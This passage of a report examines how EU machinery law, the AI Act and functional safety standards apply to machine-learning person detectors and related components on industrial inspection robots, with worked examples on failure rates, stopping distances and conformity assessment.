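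Failure rates are even harder to establish. IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures, which have a rate, from systematic failures such as design errors, which engineers prevent through careful development. A network's mistakes are systematic, since the same photograph normally produces the same wrong answer. But no known development method prevents these mistakes, so engineers have to measure how often they occur, and the result depends on the site. Suppose a person detector misses 1 person in 1,000 in clear air and 1 in 20 in steam. At a site with steam in 1% of encounters, it misses about 1.5 people per 1,000. At a site with steam in 10% of encounters, the same detector misses 5.9 per 1,000.

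Change control under clause 7.8 relies on an impact analysis. When engineers modify conventional software, they work out which modules the change affects and retest those. Retraining usually changes nearly every number in a network, so they conclude each time that everything may be affected. This makes corrections expensive, and a vendor may leave a known error in service because fixing it would require a full revalidation.

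Klüver, Greisbach and Kindermann proposed a way around these difficulties in 2024. Developers or safety experts rate how fully a system meets a list of requirements for AI methods, and a model calculates the SIL the system could achieve. This could help a team find weak points early, but the result depends on the accuracy of those ratings, and a certifier does not have to accept it.

Locherer and colleagues favour a safety case that an assessor can check one claim at a time, with indicators to monitor whether the claims still hold in service. In their example, a claim no longer holds if a detector misses a person in five successive frames. The robot cannot identify these misses from the detector's output alone, so it would need another source of information, such as a laser scanner that registers an object where the network reports nothing. They also write that notified bodies, the independent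 organisations that EU states designate to assess products, still have no accepted, systematic method for assessing AI like the one for conventional software.

### The status of ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to fill part of this gap. Experts in AI and functional safety are writing it together, and it covers the same three uses of AI as its predecessor, TR 5469.

Part 3, which gives examples of application, is furthest along in the public record. It is a committee draft, and its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The committee can now revise and recirculate it or move it towards approval. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* lists Part 2, the guidance, at the proposal stage, though that listing may be out of date. Part 1 will contain the requirements, so it matters most to a certifier, but there is no public sign that ISO and IEC have published it.

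A manufacturer gains a presumption that its product meets EU requirements by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Publishing an international technical specification would not by itself create that presumption.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the new regulation, software that performs a safety function can be a safety component, even when a company sells it without hardware.

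Annex I lists the higher-risk products. A notified body must always assess those in Part A, which include safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving", as well as machines with such systems built in. Part B includes devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions. Manufacturers may assess Part B products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In April, the Commission was still preparing its first decision to cite standards under the Regulation, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026).

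A manufacturer that needs a notified body can choose among three procedures. The body can examine a sample of the product, and the manufacturer then ensures that production matches the sample. The body can also assess the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine each unit individually. Examining a sample works better for a scanner that stays the same for ten years than for a network that its vendor retrains every few months.

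The Regulation places fairly few restrictions on planned updates. A change after sale is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it calls for certain new protective measures. A scheduled retraining would therefore not usually qualify, even if the new version were worse at detecting people. The manufacturer should still cover foreseeable updates in its risk assessment, and if a notified body examined a sample, the updated product must match the approved type. The machine must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, which would help investigators identify the version that was running.

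Other requirements apply to inspection robots whether or not they use learned perception. Depending on the risk assessment, an autonomous mobile machine must work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both. An open gas plant is not an enclosure, so a robot there normally needs detection devices. A certified laser scanner is the obvious choice for detecting most obstacles.

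The supervision rule may cause more trouble. Where relevant, the machine must have a function that lets a person follow it remotely and stop it, and it may not operate when this function is inactive. But robots often lose their radio connection behind steel vessels. The Regulation describes the supervision as "non permanent", which suggests that short gaps are acceptable, but it sets no maximum length. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on 11 November 2026 that the Commission's editorial group was still finalising its explanation of the rules for autonomous mobile machines.

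### Does a frozen network evolve by itself?

Most networks on inspection robots are frozen, meaning their parameters stay fixed after training until the next update. Whether such a network belongs in Part A depends on whether it has "self-evolving behaviour", a term the European Union did not define.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that frozen networks do count, because their behaviour comes from learning even if the learning has stopped. The law firm Gowling WLG takes the same view in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), where it expects any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions to need a notified body. Recital 54 of the Regulation supports this view. It lists data dependence, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for treating these systems strictly, and a frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on data as one that keeps learning. However, Intertek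 sells assessment services, so it benefits if more products need them.

The wording of the Regulation, however, suggests that a frozen network does not count as self-evolving. Part A requires both self-evolving behaviour and machine learning, and *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, also treats these as separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, the requirement for self-evolving behaviour would be redundant. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, a phrase that fits a machine that changes after sale. ISO guidance (2021) on machine learning in machinery distinguishes training from inference, the stage at which the trained system operates, and a frozen network on a robot only performs inference.

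Recital 55 supports arguments both for and against exempting a frozen network. It exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, but "programmed" is an odd description of a network trained on thousands of photographs.

The narrow reading fits the text of Part A better, but the broad one fits lawmakers' stated reasons for it. The Commission's guide should help, but IBF Solutions reports that the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions by October. The guide will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning definitively. Until then, a manufacturer with a network in a safety function would be wise to plan for a notified body. Doing so unnecessarily wastes time and money, but a manufacturer that wrongly declares conformity by itself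 may have to withdraw robots already in use.

### Three components under these rules

The table shows how both readings apply to components a site might use. It assumes that the person detector and the OOD detector are frozen networks, that the site relies on them for safety, and that no harmonised standard fully covers them.

| Component | If frozen networks count as self-evolving | If they do not |
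|---|---|---|
| Gauge reader that only reports | Maker assesses the robot itself | The same |
| Person detector sold separately | Notified body | Notified body, because it is a device that detects people |
| Person detector that the robot maker builds in | Notified body for that system | Maker can probably assess the robot itself |
| OOD detector with a veto, sold separately | Notified body | Maker can probably assess it itself, unless it counts as a logic unit |

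A gauge reader that only reports readings is not a safety component of the robot under the Machinery Regulation, however much the plant relies on it. The regulation covers the dangers of the machine, and misreading a dial does not make the robot more dangerous. The danger from a misreading comes from the vessel, which has its own rules.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, might still cover the reader in another way. Its separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of gas, and its recitals give systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component in critical infrastructure. A reader that an operator relies on to catch dangerous pressures in a gas compression plant could come under the gas supply entry, but one in a refinery probably would not. These rules apply from 2 December 2027, and the provider would mostly carry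 out the assessment itself.

**Person detector.** If a network is the only thing that stops the robot for people, it clearly performs a safety function. The reading of "self-evolving" matters most when the robot maker builds the detector into the robot, because Part B's list appears to cover detection devices only as separate products. The narrow reading would have the odd result that a detector needs outside assessment when a supplier sells it to the robot maker but not when the robot maker builds it, which is another argument for the broad reading.

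The Regulation also requires that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations. A network that misses one person in a thousand cannot on its own meet this requirement, although the Regulation allows for cases where the state of the art makes it impossible to meet an objective fully. The simplest solution is a certified scanner that stops the robot when the network fails.

Even when a robot has a scanner, engineers have to check whether safety also depends on the network. Suppose the network slows the robot from 1 m/s to 0.45 m/s when it detects a person, and the scanner's stop zone is sized for the lower speed. With braking at 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.05 metres to stop from 0.45 m/s but 0.25 metres from 1 m/s. If the network misses the person, the scanner may stop the robot too late, so the network is part of the safety function. Engineers can avoid this by sizing the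 zone for full speed.

Suppose a software company sells an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that stops the robot from stepping forward when the camera's view of the floor looks unfamiliar. The Regulation defines a safety component as one that is designed or intended for a safety function, is sold separately, endangers people if it fails, and is not needed for the machine to work. The detector meets this definition if the site relies on it to catch missing floor panels, but probably not if fences already protect every opening and it only saves the robot from falls.

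Adding a learned monitor to a learned component can leave the manufacturer with two networks to certify instead of one. A check written in ordinary code, such as a limit on overexposed pixels, may still be a safety component, but under recital 55 the compulsory assessment for self-evolving systems does not cover software that cannot learn. This is a good legal reason to prefer a simple image-quality check where it catches the same failures as a learned monitor.

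Automatic recalibration is risky under either reading. A detector that keeps adding new photographs to its calibration set and moving its own threshold changes its behaviour after sale. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent a machine from changing its own settings where this could lead to a hazardous situation. This rule seems meant to prevent changes such as a detector gradually coming to accept photographs from a greasy lens. Engineers can avoid the problem by keeping the threshold fixed until a person approves a new one.

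A vendor also has some influence over how the law treats its product, because the rules in both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act depend partly on what a component is intended to do. The vendor may be tempted to market the detector as a way to improve uptime, so a buyer who plans to rely on it for safety should ask the vendor to state the safety purpose in the documents.

### The 2026 change and the dispute over it

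The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery out of the AI Act's regime for high-risk AI, which would otherwise have applied directly. The Commission must instead use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the AI concerned.

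The change covers only machinery. The law on equipment for explosive atmospheres stays on the AI Act's list of directly regulated products, so a network that cut the robot's power to prevent ignition could still be directly subject to the AI Act.

In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for companies that use and sell digital technology, welcomes the change and estimates that it will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE bases this figure on a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, and does not separate the cost of the second assessment from the cost of meeting the AI requirements. The cost of meeting the requirements will largely return with the delegated acts. The duplication may also have been smaller than the phrase "double conformity assessment" suggests.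 Under the earlier rules, as Locherer and colleagues describe them, a manufacturer would have followed the machinery procedure with added AI checks, such as access to the training data.

In Social Europe, authors from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) object that the change leaves workers without AI-specific protection for up to two years. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but the ETUC authors point out that a standard cannot create a protection the law does not contain. Those standards are also late, which was one of the EU's reasons for amending the AI Act.

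The dates weaken the ETUC argument about a gap. The AI Act's rules for such products were due to apply on 2 August 2027, but the same 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for products that remain under the Act. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its new requirements no later than those products. The postponement delays protection for workers by a year, but the move to machinery law would not add to that delay.

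The ETUC paper makes a stronger case about what happens if the Commission is late or the requirements are weaker. Under the old arrangement, the AI Act would have applied on its set date without further legislation. Now there will be nothing to apply until the Commission acts, and Parliament and the Council then have at least two months to object. A robot maker designing a product for 2028 also does not yet know the detailed requirements it will have to meet.

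They also write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, which is only partly right. For autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, it requires the manufacturer to keep records of safety-related decisions for a year. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times. These rules would cover the missing record in the forklift example if a frozen network counts as self-evolving, but that term is undefined and its meaning is disputed. If a frozen network does not count, the gap that the ETUC authors describe is wider.

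Their last concern is that lawmakers might narrow the definition of "safety component". The 2026 amendment excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience, automation or performance. But the definition still includes components intended to prevent harm and those whose failure endangers people, so an emergency brake remains covered.

### Britain and the sector bodies

Great Britain is likely to follow the EU with a delay. According to Gowling WLG, the government announced on 25 February 2026 that it would keep accepting CE-marked machinery that meets the new EU Regulation. It also intends to update its 2008 machinery regulations with similar measures, and planned to apply the EU Regulation in Northern Ireland by October 2026. Gowling WLG expects British law to require outside assessment of machine learning in safety functions, but manufacturers selling in Britain do not yet have a final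 text.

The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes mobile offshore units and the machinery installed on them, but not fixed offshore platforms. It is unclear whether a robot that visits a mobile unit for a few weeks counts as "installed". A maker that also sells to onshore plants will need the CE marking anyway.

Classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and offshore units and check compliance, have started to address learned systems directly. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) call for continuous monitoring and adjustment.

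DNV's recommended assurance argument is consistent with the evidence that HSE and other British bodies asked for in Manchester in 2024. None of these bodies appears to have published an acceptable failure rate for a gauge reader or a person detector, so the operator has to propose one and defend it.

For an oil and gas site, the most demanding review may therefore be of the plant rather than the robot. An offshore operator in British waters cannot run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. If that safety case relies on a worker's daily round to catch rising pressure, replacing the worker with a robot changes the safety argument, and the robot's CE marking is not enough to justify the change.
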